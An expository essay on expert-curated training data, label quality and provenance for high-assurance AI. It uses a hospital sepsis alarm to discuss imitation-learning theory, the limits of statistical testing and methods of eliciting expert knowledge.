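# Expert-curated training data and data provenance for high-assurance AI

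## Expert data, web data and high assurance: the background

Expert-curated training data is material that people with recognised skill in a field have written, chosen, labelled or corrected to train an AI system. Large language models are trained mostly on a web-scale corpus, which is text that developers gather mainly by crawling the web. Such a corpus now usually contains trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Whether expert material could replace that text, or make up for its faults, matters most in high-assurance settings, where an organisation may use a system only if documented evidence justifies confidence that it will behave acceptably.

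An intensive care unit is such a setting. Software there can warn staff when a patient is developing sepsis, the organ failure that follows when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. These products draw on the patient's electronic record. The trade outlet MedTech Dive reports that Bayesian Health's product uses laboratory results, vital signs, procedures and medications, and adds a flag such as "sepsis risk high" to the record. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent rise in mortality. Such software is already common. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, told them that 125 health-care organisations were running version 1 of its sepsis model in May 2025 and 78 were running version 2.

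Suppose an inspector asks the alarm's builders what data it learned from. When the US device regulator, the FDA (2024), authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, it required makers of such software to explain how they decided which patients in the training and test data had sepsis, and to summarise where the data came from. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced on the website Innolitics, describes the data Prenosis used. The training set held 2,366 patients from three hospitals in Illinois and Missouri. Their labels came from a software version of the current sepsis definition and from three physicians who reviewed charts without seeing the product's score. The test set held another 746 patients from three other hospitals. The summary also includes a warning that nobody has validated the product for intensive care, so the builders of an intensive-care alarm could not simply reuse Prenosis's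 answers.

There is also a more basic difficulty. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* notes that no test confirms sepsis, so every positive label in the training data is either a clinician's judgement or the output of a rule used in place of that judgement.

### Training stages, and where experts come in

The ImmunoScore is small by the standards of current AI. It is a random forest, which averages the estimates of 1,000 decision trees over at most 22 inputs, and it needs no web text. The choice between expert and web data arises when the builders add a language model, for example to interpret the nurses' free-text notes and explain each warning. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of some 150 studies, divides the training of such models into pretraining and post-training.

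In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text, including medical text, but it may also have learned many of the corpus's mistakes.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same prediction exercise on a far smaller set of examples that show the behaviour developers want, such as a patient's notes followed by the assessment a good clinician would write. Reinforcement learning does not require an example answer. The model produces several attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a program, such as one that runs tests on computer code. In medicine a program can rarely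 grade the answers, so developers use people, or another model that applies a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria. Li and colleagues warn that the grader then becomes part of the data, because if a developer keeps the rubric or the grader's instructions hidden, outsiders cannot tell a better model from one that has learned a particular grader's preferences.

Expert data can enter at any of these points, and in several forms.

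| Form | Where it enters | In the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Pretraining | Intensive-care textbooks and treatment guidelines |
| Labels | Supervised training, testing | A specialist's verdict on whether, and when, a patient had sepsis |
| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | A full assessment of a patient in a senior doctor's words |
| Reasoning traces (written records of the steps towards an answer) | Supervised fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning that scores each step | The path from a rising lactate level to a suspected infection |
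| Rubrics | Reinforcement learning, testing | Credit for noting the lactate, a penalty for ignoring recent surgery |
| Rules | Labelling, or limits around the finished system | No score while a required measurement is missing |
| Test cases | After training | Charts from other hospitals, with agreed verdicts |

These differ in how much of the expert's thinking they record. A label records the doctor's conclusion but not how the doctor reached it. A trace is meant to record both, though Li and colleagues caution that a long trace doesn't prove the reasoning was sound, since written reasons can omit whatever actually drove the answer.

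### Three proposals

People who call for expert data in high-stakes AI can mean different things. The most demanding version is to train only on expert data. The ImmunoScore comes fairly close, which is attractive because the company could give an inspector all the data the system learned from. This is much harder for a language model, because sepsis specialists have written far less than a trillion tokens.

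A more common approach is to add expert data to a model that has already learned from the web. This can work with surprisingly few examples, but according to Li and colleagues, a small set of demonstrations brings out strong behaviour only when the skill is already within the pretrained model's capabilities. If so, much of the alarm's competence would still come from the web text, and an inspector who read every expert demonstration would have seen only a small part of what shaped it.

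Developers could also train on whatever data works and reserve the experts for testing and constraining the model. Intensivists would write the test cases and set rules, such as the one that withholds a score when a measurement is missing. The safety argument would then depend much less on where the training data came from and almost entirely on testing, which is limited when failures are rare.

Under any of these proposals, "expert data helps" can mean three things. The alarm may become more competent, catching more sepsis on an ordinary day. It may become more robust, so that it keeps working under distribution shift, when patients or equipment differ from those in the training data. Or the builders may be able to make a better assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Good records could strengthen the assurance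 case even if the alarm caught no more cases of sepsis.

### What makes data good

Data quality has several parts. Accuracy means that labels and statements match the facts. Coverage means that the data span the operational domain, the range of conditions in which the system has to work. Consistency means that similar cases have similar labels, relevance means that the data relate to the task, and currency means that they reflect present knowledge and practice. Many sepsis datasets have one of these qualities but lack another.

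Even the accuracy of a sepsis alarm is hard to measure. Many developers compute the labels they treat as correct by applying a published definition of sepsis to stored records. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues, 2022) compared such labels with senior intensivists' daily judgements of each patient in a German surgical intensive care unit. The definitions caught around 70 per cent of what the doctors called sepsis. Their clinical criteria caught only about 55 per cent when the task was to detect its onset, which is the purpose of an alarm. Some of the disagreements may be the doctors' mistakes, since there is no independent standard to settle them. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, describes another risk of computed labels, circularity. If the definition and the alarm both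 use the same blood pressures and laboratory values, the alarm may just reproduce the definition and detect nothing earlier.

BIAlert, a sepsis alarm from a hospital in Palma de Mallorca, has many expert labels. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio et al., 2026) describes a cohort of 203,755 patients with 11,864 sepsis episodes, which a specialist unit checked within hours of detection. But every patient came from one 450-bed hospital between 2014 and 2018. The unit also kept using an older definition of sepsis after a newer one became available in 2016, partly to keep its labels comparable from year to year.

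Coverage within that one hospital is harder to judge. Such alarms are often measured by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. BIAlert reached 0.975 in the emergency department and 0.857 in intensive care, where the estimate was also much less certain. The gap might mean that the data include too few intensive-care cases, but adding more may not close it. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 of Epic's model on about 250,000 encounters from their own hospital group, and its AUC for sepsis within eight hours was still lower in intensive care (0.76) than in the emergency department (0.90). Nearly everyone in intensive care has failing organs, so sepsis stands out less.

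Dutta and colleagues applied three accepted definitions of sepsis to 198,494 encounters from the same hospital group. The definition that researchers favour gave 5,832 cases, the one used for US hospital quality reporting gave 2,366, and the one used for public-health surveillance gave 3,881. None of these counts is a mistake, but a training set that combined data from hospitals using different definitions would contain contradictory labels for the same kind of patient.

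Labels can also become outdated even when nobody has made an error. The researchers' definition relies on SOFA, a 1996 score of organ failure that was updated in October 2025. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, ran both versions on 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infection. The sepsis label changed for about 10 per cent of them. The new score added 5,103 patients and dropped 2,646, largely because it treats breathing support and urine output differently. They advise hospitals to use both scores until experts settle on updated criteria, which leaves the alarm's builders with two defensible sets of labels. Some builders could compute neither, because large clinical datasets often lack the measurements that the score requires, according to *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review.

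Provenance is the documented record of where data came from and what has been done to it since. It differs from quality, because a dataset can have excellent provenance and still be wrong for the job. For example, Persson, Östling and colleagues (2021), in *A Machine Learning Sepsis Prediction Algorithm for Intended Intensive Care Unit Use*, developed a sepsis alarm for European intensive care units using MIMIC-III, a research dataset of American patients. An inspector could trace those records easily and still doubt their relevance to a ward in Stockholm. Conversely, a hospital may hold superb labels with no record of who made them or by what rule, and an inspector would have no way to tell them from poor ones.

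Public records do not always show what data a product was developed on. The FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's product on 30 April. The product's entry in a database that Innolitics maintains lists 7,732 hospital encounters at four hospitals as the test data, but the field for development data is blank. The regulator may still have seen that information, since the database is a third party's, but a hospital choosing an alarm would have to look for it elsewhere.

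### The case for and the case against

The first argument for expert data is that its labels can be traced to the people who gave them. An inspector who doubts a label can find the doctor responsible and ask why. Expert labels should also contain fewer errors. Borges-Sa and colleagues point out that labels taken from discharge codes misclassify cases and reflect how an illness ended, whereas an alarm has to detect how it begins. For assurance, the strongest advantage of expert data may be its small size. A small team could re-examine 2,366 patient records, while one person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need more than five thousand years to read a trillion tokens.

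But expert labelling is expensive and, above all, slow. In Lindner and colleagues' 22-bed unit, senior doctors completed 7,291 questionnaires in just under a year, which produced one set of labels per patient per day from a single ward. A rule can label every hour of every stay in a hospital group overnight. Expert data therefore tends to be narrow, and careful curation can narrow it further. Li and colleagues note that for AI agents, which act over many steps, records tidied to show only successes lose the failures and recoveries a model needs to learn from. Experts also make mistakes. The German intensivists agreed almost perfectly on whether a patient had sepsis but only slightly on whether to suspect an infection, even though sepsis is by definition a response to infection.

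### Who counts as an expert

Expert-curated data depends on who counts as an expert, which machine-learning papers often leave undefined. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning papers with terms such as "domain expert" or "non-expert" in their titles. They found no explicit definition in 51 of them, and for 29 of those they could not work one out from the rest of the text. Where they could identify a basis, it was usually a degree or certificate, a job, or time spent in the field. Standards varied widely. One team recruited board-certified dermatologists, another wanted engineers with more than ten years in machine maintenance, and a third team's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Because the search covered only titles and only papers in English, the proportions are at best a rough guide to the field.

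Choosing experts by formal qualifications can also select the wrong people. Díaz and Smith describe a project to find Twitter posts that might predict violence, in which community members recognised details about gangs that graduate students in social work had missed, even after training. If expertise required a medical degree, an intensive-care nurse with twenty years' experience would not count as an expert on sepsis. The experts in these papers also had little say: they mostly supplied data or explained facts, and helped decide what the system should predict in only four instances. For a sepsis alarm, that decision includes which definition of sepsis to adopt and how early a warning must come to be useful. An intensivist's judgement probably matters more there than in labelling one more chart after thousands of others.

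The alarm's builders would do better to record what their experts could know than to write "expert-labelled" on the file. Innolitics describes the ImmunoScore's labellers only as a team of three physicians, without giving their specialties or years of practice. They worked from charts after the event. The German labels came from senior intensivists who were treating the patients that same day. Lindner and colleagues think this difference is important because a doctor who reconstructs a diagnosis from the record never examined the patient and did not help decide what to look for next.

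## What theory says about learning from experts and from clean data

A sepsis system could still fail even if every label came from a good doctor who had examined the patient, and theory explains several of the ways. One of them arises only when the system's output changes its later inputs. A system that recommends fluids and drugs every hour has a large effect on its inputs, because staff who follow its advice change the blood pressure reading it receives an hour later, whereas an alarm that scores charts has little effect on the next chart.

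Imitation learning means training a system to copy an expert's decisions. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, builders treat the expert's records as ordinary labelled examples, each pairing a state (such as a patient's condition) with an action (what the doctor did). Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction is a special case, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Results about imitation learning are therefore relevant to language models, although these models break many of the assumptions behind those results.

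### How errors compound

Supervised learning theory usually assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed what can happen when a learner's own actions determine which cases it encounters.

Let *e* be the learner's error rate, or how often its choice differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Suppose the task lasts *T* steps and a bad step adds at most 1 to the total loss. The learner stays on the expert's path until its first mistake, and the probability that it makes a mistake somewhere along that path is at most *eT*. After that mistake, it may reach states the expert never visited. Because *e* doesn't limit its errors there, in the worst case it errs at every remaining step, adding up to *T* to the loss. Multiplying this loss by the probability of a mistake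 shows that the learner's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at most *eT*².

With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, *eT*² is 10 bad steps per task. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected number of bad steps would be *eT*, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the task quadruples *eT*² but only doubles *eT*.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) say in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the worst case does occur in some problems. They also cite a milder example, in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. It sees the correct previous item in training, but its own prediction in use. Their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same *e* and *T*. This happens in a yes-or-no sequence if one slip reverses every later answer until another slip reverses them back.

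The theorem assumes only a fixed number of steps, a cap on the cost of each, and an error rate measured on the expert's states. A language model can satisfy all of these, but the theorem only limits how badly a learner can do, and one that notices its mistakes may do far better. A popular argument about language models overlooks this. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that if each token is wrong with probability *e*, a text of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At *e* = 0.001, that is 90 per cent for 100 tokens and 37 per cent for 1,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any single error makes the whole text wrong. The paper disputes this, arguing that models can make small errors in individual tokens and still preserve the overall meaning.

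Errors also tend to compound less when actions are discrete choices, such as tokens, than when they are continuous, such as setting the rate of an infusion. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this. Builders have to change how they collect the demonstrations or how the system carries out its actions.

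### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert labels the states that the learner actually reaches, in repeated rounds:

1. The expert performs the task while the builders record each state and action. They train a first policy, a rule for choosing actions, on these records.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included. The expert may take control at some steps, less often in each round.
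3. For every state reached, the expert gives the action they would have chosen. This becomes a label, even where the policy did something else.
4. The builders add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

Bagnell (2015) reports in *An Invitation to Imitation* that plain imitation failed three or four times a lap in a driving game, and that no amount of extra data fixed this. With DAgger, the expert's examples also include the edge of the road and how to steer back from it, and the same number of examples quickly brought failures close to zero.

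The extra cost is guaranteed to be at most *uTe* plus a constant, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover in about three steps, the main term in the example is 0.3. If the mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, which brings the term back to 10. For example, a doctor can often make up for a late dose of fluid, but not for a fatal overdose. Unlike the *e* in the earlier bound, this *e* is the error of the best single policy over all the states the learners visited, including the strange ones, so it may be harder to keep low.

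DAgger's proof requires an expert who can answer over many rounds and a learning method with a "no-regret" guarantee, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight as the rounds accumulate. Bagnell notes that such guarantees cover linear predictors and a few similar methods. They don't cover the neural networks behind language models, though he adds that DAgger often works well without such a guarantee.

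Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tested the method on language models that repair software. Their two models solved 27.3 and 29.8 per cent of the problems in a standard test, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best alternative. That alternative also trained on states the learner had reached, so the margin compares two ways of correcting a learner and does not measure the gain over plain imitation. The expert was a larger coding model that answered at every turn, which few hospitals could ask their intensivists to do.

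An expert must also be useful in the bad states, and being good at the task doesn't ensure this. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) points out that a teacher model may solve a problem from scratch yet give poor guidance when it has to continue a student model's flawed reasoning. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) measured this on exercises where the student had left an error uncorrected. When the teacher had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of its next operation, the share of appropriate continuations fell from 80.2 to 56.2 per cent for one model and from 83.8 to 60.2 per cent for another. Human experts may do better, since they can reject what came before, but these experiments did not test them.

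### When long tasks do no extra harm

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra proved that plain imitation need not do worse on longer tasks, under conditions that Rohatgi and colleagues restate. The quadratic bound alone suggests that it would fail on long tasks.

The demonstrations must be independent, complete runs by the expert. The model must be able to represent the expert's policy, a condition called realisability, and the set of policies it can represent must not become more complex as tasks get longer. Using the same parameters at every step is one way to keep that complexity from growing. Training must use the log loss, which penalises the model more when it assigns a lower probability to the expert's action. Each run must receive a single overall score on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1.

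With *N* candidate policies and *n* demonstrations, the learner's average score is, with probability at least 1 − *d*, at most √(2 ln(*N*/*d*)/*n*) below the expert's. For a trillion candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and *d* = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.08. This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps in a run.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. They take the error rate per step as given, and their first factor of *T* comes from adding up that rate over the run. The newer proof doesn't need that sum because the log loss controls the whole run directly. Ross and Bagnell's second factor comes from penalizing every bad step, whereas the newer result gives each run a single score.

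Realisability is the condition most likely to fail for a language model. Rohatgi and colleagues give two reasons: the model may be too limited to represent the expert, or the expert may have information that the model doesn't receive. For example, an intensivist at the bedside may see mottled skin that nobody enters in the record. When realisability fails, the length of the text matters again, because even if the best available model has only a small error, ordinary next-token training can produce a model whose error is larger by a factor of roughly that length. Error here means a squared distance between the model's and the expert's distributions over whole texts.

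Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show why with an example in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. A model with one adjustable number has to handle a common type of prompt and a rare one. The best setting handles the common type perfectly and fails on the rare one. But log loss adds up over tokens, so a long, badly predicted text from the rare type produces a very large loss. Training therefore leads to a setting that suits the rare type and does badly on the common one, even with infinite data and perfect optimisation.

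For a simplified class of linear models, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that reduces the amplification to about the square root of the length, so a factor of order 100 becomes one of order 10. Assuming a standard conjecture about computational hardness, they also proved that no efficient algorithm can do better in general if it must return a model from the same class. Neither result establishes how much amplification occurs in a real language model.

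Even with realisability, the formula gives no useful number for a large model. An 8-billion-parameter model that stores 16 bits per parameter has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings. With that as *N*, the bound is uninformative unless there are more than about 180 billion demonstrations. This count is crude, since fine-tuning probably explores only a tiny part of the possibilities. But a hospital can't use the formula to calculate an error rate without knowing how small that part is.

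### Why correct labels are not enough

Compounding error is a distribution shift that the learner causes. Other shifts have causes outside the learner, and correct labels protect against them only if the training data cover the right cases.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) expresses this with a coverage factor, which compares how often each state occurs in use with how often it occurred in training. Its bound on the error in use is the training error multiplied by this factor. Suppose transplant recipients make up 0.1 per cent of the sepsis alarm's training records, and the alarm is wrong about all of them but no one else. Its error rate will be 0.1 per cent on patients like those in its training data, but 10 per cent on a ward where one patient in ten has had a transplant. That is a hundredfold increase, even if every training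 label is correct. If the training data had contained no transplant recipients, the bound would not apply.

A model can also learn the wrong rule from correct labels. If doctors at the training hospital order a lactate test only when they already suspect sepsis, a model could do well there by checking whether someone ordered the test, but it would fail at a hospital that tests everyone on admission. When "the test was ordered" and "the patient shows signs of sepsis" fit every training label equally well, more labels of the same kind can't distinguish the two rules. The builders need cases where the rules predict different labels, such as routine tests on healthy patients.

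Correct labels can go out of date, as some sepsis labels did when the organ-failure score was updated. Clean data can therefore make a system more competent on familiar cases without making it much more robust.

### Random and systematic mistakes

When labels are wrong, the pattern of the mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose each doctor mislabels a chart 20 per cent of the time, independently of the other doctors and of the type of case. A majority of five doctors will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 about 0.04 per cent. A model can get a similar benefit from one label per chart if it pools many similar charts. Large neural networks can memorise individual charts along with their wrong labels, which reduces the benefit.

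Unlike random errors, a mistake that experts share doesn't average out as more data are added. Suppose doctors trained in the same tradition overestimate the share of patients with sepsis by ten percentage points. With 100 charts, random variation might add or subtract another five points or so. With 10,000 charts, the random variation shrinks to about half a point, which makes the builders more confident in the estimate even though it is still ten points too high.

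Testing may not reveal the problem, because the same doctors often label the test set. A model that has learned their mistake will then score well for repeating it. Random errors in test labels, by contrast, make a good model look worse than it is. Experts can agree closely and still share a mistake, so the builders need an independent check, such as later laboratory results or doctors with different training.

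Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, found a systematic error of this sort in a teacher model that scored each token a student model produced during simulated household, shopping and science tasks. When the teacher took over from the student midway, it finished more tasks than the student. But when scoring, it did not mark down needless delays, because one more search or look around seemed reasonable on its own. Students trained on those scores ran out of turns in about a third of household and science episodes and more than half of shopping episodes. A senior doctor who reviews each decision to "repeat the test and wait" separately could make the same mistake.

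More scores from the same teacher would have contained the same bias, so Zhao and Yu corrected the teacher by training it to give the scores it would give after seeing a successful ending. Students trained by the corrected teacher beat the best rival method by 12.8 percentage points on average. The comparison used only small models in simulated tasks, but it is good evidence that improving the expert can help more than changing which states the expert labels.

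### How much testing can prove

Testing the finished system can substitute for careful control of its training data when the failures of concern are common, but ruling out rare failures can take an impractical number of tests.

If a system fails each trial with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, solves for *p* by taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients.

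A team therefore needs about 30,000 trials with no failures to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total. Even a system whose true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials and so missing the target. For comparison, the Sepsis ImmunoScore's test set had 746 patients. Even if some type of failure had never occurred among them, its rate could have been bounded only at about 1 in 250.

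Stricter targets soon become impossible to test. Testing a limit of one failure per billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years on a single machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability of life-critical software. Running several separately written programs together doesn't solve the problem, because the reliability calculation assumes that they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify that assumption at such low failure rates. Two language models trained on much the same web text seem even less likely to fail independently.

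The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the system stays the same and that someone notices every failure. These assumptions may not hold for language models, because users write prompts that testers did not foresee, developers update the model, and graders can miss a fluent wrong answer. The trials must be independent too, which is hard to achieve. If 30,000 hourly scores come from 300 patients, and each patient's scores tend to succeed or fail together, the test may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials. The bound would then be about 1 in 100.

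An assurance case for rare failures therefore has to use evidence about the data and the development process. A record that the training set contained no transplant recipients can reveal a weakness that thousands of random tests might miss. An inspector who knows who labelled the charts, and by what rule, can look for shared mistakes. Such evidence can rule out particular causes of failure or show where to test next.

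The theory does not produce a failure rate, though. The imitation theorems take an error rate as an input or bound it under assumptions that language models don't meet. Statisticians can combine test results with prior knowledge, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, discusses. In a simple version, prior knowledge worth 20,000 failure-free trials would cut the number of trials needed from 30,000 to 10,000. But somebody has to justify the 20,000, and an inspector can't use any of these theorems to work out how many trials a careful labelling protocol is worth.

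## How expert knowledge is elicited, and how much of it is missed

An inspector who reads the rules behind a set of labels relies on the experts having said what they know, but often they can't. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and the part we can't tell is usually called tacit knowledge. Elicitation is any planned procedure for drawing knowledge or judgements out of an expert. Many of the people who built AI systems in the 1970s and 1980s had elicitation as their only source of knowledge.

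Expert systems are programs that reason with rules obtained from specialists. The best known is Stanford University's MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Its several hundred rules took the form "if the bacterium stains this way and has this shape, there is some evidence that it belongs to this group". In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists rated treatment plans for ten meningitis patients without knowing which plans came from the program. They found MYCIN's plans acceptable 65 per cent of the time, against 62.5 per cent for the best Stanford faculty member. In a narrow field, the knowledge that experts can state may be enough for expert-level advice.

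MYCIN's rules were slow to produce. A programmer and a doctor would run a case, find the faulty conclusion, agree on a new rule and try the next case. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Even with good rules, MYCIN did not come into routine use. Swaffield (1990), in *Development of a Structured Method for Knowledge Elicitation*, attributes this partly to the system's poor fit with its surroundings and a dialogue that gave users little control and accepted only one- or two-word answers.

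A language model depends less on what experts manage to say, because its pretraining may supply knowledge they leave out. However, an inspector can't see what the pretraining supplied.

### The main methods

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every expert the same prepared questions. *Domain Knowledge Elicitation for Data Curation to Promote Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence*, by Clemens-Sewall, Rafkin and Cervantes, proposes twelve questions to ask about a dataset, and several suit the sepsis alarm. One is what a missing value means. The answer could reveal that doctors order a lactate test only when they already suspect sepsis. Another is whether a trained person could work out the label from the recorded features alone and, if not, which features are missing. Such interviews are cheap and bring out facts about the work, but they rely on the expert's general description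 of it.

In the think-aloud method, the expert performs a task instead of describing the work in general terms. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the standard form, in which the expert says whatever comes to mind while solving a problem but does not try to explain those thoughts, because explaining adds reasoning that might not otherwise have occurred. The researcher prompts only to keep the expert talking, then transcribes the recording and codes each remark as a step.

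Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, tested whether thinking aloud changes how people reason. They asked 640 people to think aloud while combining four numbers to make 24, and gave another 60 the same task without that instruction. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49 per cent and the others 53 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The think-aloud group also took about seven seconds longer on average, at 125 seconds. The same problems were hard for both groups, so there was no sign that talking changed how people reasoned. The participants were not experts, though, and arithmetic is probably easier to put into words than a judgement made by glancing at a patient. Even with arithmetic, almost a fifth of the recordings contained nothing relevant, although software reminded people to speak.

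The traditional objection to the method is that it takes too much labour. The 4,947 usable recordings would have taken 816 hours to code at the pace of Wurgaft and colleagues' human coders. A language model coded them in under two hours for $74, although it agreed with the human coders less well than they agreed with each other.

Card sorting and repertory grids are more artificial. In a card sort, the expert sorts cards labelled with concepts or cases into piles, says what the cards in each pile have in common, and then groups the piles. Swaffield cites a study in which physicists grouped problems by the laws needed to solve them, while novices grouped them by superficial features.

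In a repertory grid, a method from the psychologist George Kelly's work in the 1950s, the interviewer names three patients and asks the intensivist how one differs from the other two. If the answer is that one had "gone quiet", the intensivist then rates every patient from 1 to 5 on a scale from "gone quiet" to "chatty". More comparisons produce more scales, and the interviewer looks for pairs of scales with similar ratings. With five patients, the ratings on two scales can differ by at most 20 points in total. If "gone quiet" and "grey skin" differ by only 2, they match at 90 per cent, and the interviewer asks whether quiet patients are always grey. This can uncover an association the expert had never noticed, though it may hold only for those five patients.

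With ripple-down rules, which Paul Compton and colleagues developed in Sydney in the late 1980s, the expert corrects the system one case at a time instead of stating general knowledge. Suppose the alarm has a rule to warn when a patient has low blood pressure and fever, and it goes off for a patient whose pressure is low because of an epidural anaesthetic. The intensivist rejects the warning. The software then displays the earlier patient who prompted the rule, and the intensivist picks a feature that distinguishes the two, in this case the epidural. The software attaches this to the rule as an exception. The exception applies only when the original rule has fired, so it can't change conclusions in other cases.

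A Sydney hospital used the method in the early 1990s to add comments to laboratory reports. Its system began with about 200 rules and grew to more than 2,000 as pathologists corrected it during their ordinary work. The method is useful for assurance because every rule comes with the case that prompted it, and a hospital could easily record who wrote it. But experts correct only the mistakes they notice. A false alarm bothers someone immediately, but the person who writes the rules may never learn about a missed case of sepsis.

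### Interviewing a nurse about one patient

The critical decision method, published by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues in 1989, reconstructs a real and difficult event. For the sepsis alarm, an interview might go like this:

1. The interviewer asks an experienced nurse for a case in which her judgement made a difference. She chooses a man whose chart looked normal when she called the doctor, and who turned out to have sepsis.
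2. She tells the story once without interruption.
3. Together they build a timeline. At 2.00 he stops answering in full sentences. At 2.40 she notices that his feet are cold. At 3.10 she calls the doctor, and at 4.30 his blood pressure falls.
4. The interviewer returns to each decision and asks what she saw, what she expected to happen next and what else she considered. Phrases like "I just knew" are a cue to ask more, because they often cover a step she has skipped.
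5. The interviewer changes the facts. Would she have called if he had just had a sedative? She says she would have waited, which reveals a condition she had not mentioned.

The builders now have two possible inputs (speech and cold feet), an exception for sedation, and evidence that a person could have raised the alarm 80 minutes before the blood pressure fell. They may also find that nobody records speech or cold feet, so the model could not learn to use them.

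Real interviews have produced this kind of material. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* discusses interviews that Beth Crandall and colleagues held with expert nurses in neonatal intensive care.

In a 1993 interview study, 25 of the 70 cues that nurses used to recognise sepsis in premature babies did not appear in the medical or training literature. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) used the same interview method with five less experienced nurses and 14 whom managers had nominated as experts in assessing patients. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) drew on such interviews to write realistic sepsis scenarios for training student nurses.

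The method has a bias that matters for training data. Swaffield points out that memorable incidents tend to bring out knowledge of exceptions, not of the ordinary cases that make up most of the work. The nurse also knows how her story ended and is more likely to describe a success than a false alarm. Builders would also need to ask about the cases she missed and the calls she made needlessly.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recording the decisions behind a task as well as the visible actions. The analyst typically outlines the task, then interviews several experts separately about each step, asking what they do, what they look for and what would make them do something else. The analyst then merges the answers into one description. Most of the evidence on what experts leave out comes from comparing such a description with an expert's unaided account.

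### What surgeons leave out

For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons as each taught a junior doctor to perform a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera). They told the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then went through the videos with the surgeons and used their answers to write a checklist of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions. (The paper gives the number of decisions as both 14 and 16, but 16 fits its percentages better.) The table gives the share of the checklist that each surgeon covered while teaching.

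| Surgeon | Steps: what to do | Steps: how to do it | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automation. In their account, the steps of a skill run together after years of practice and no longer need conscious attention, so the expert loses access to them.

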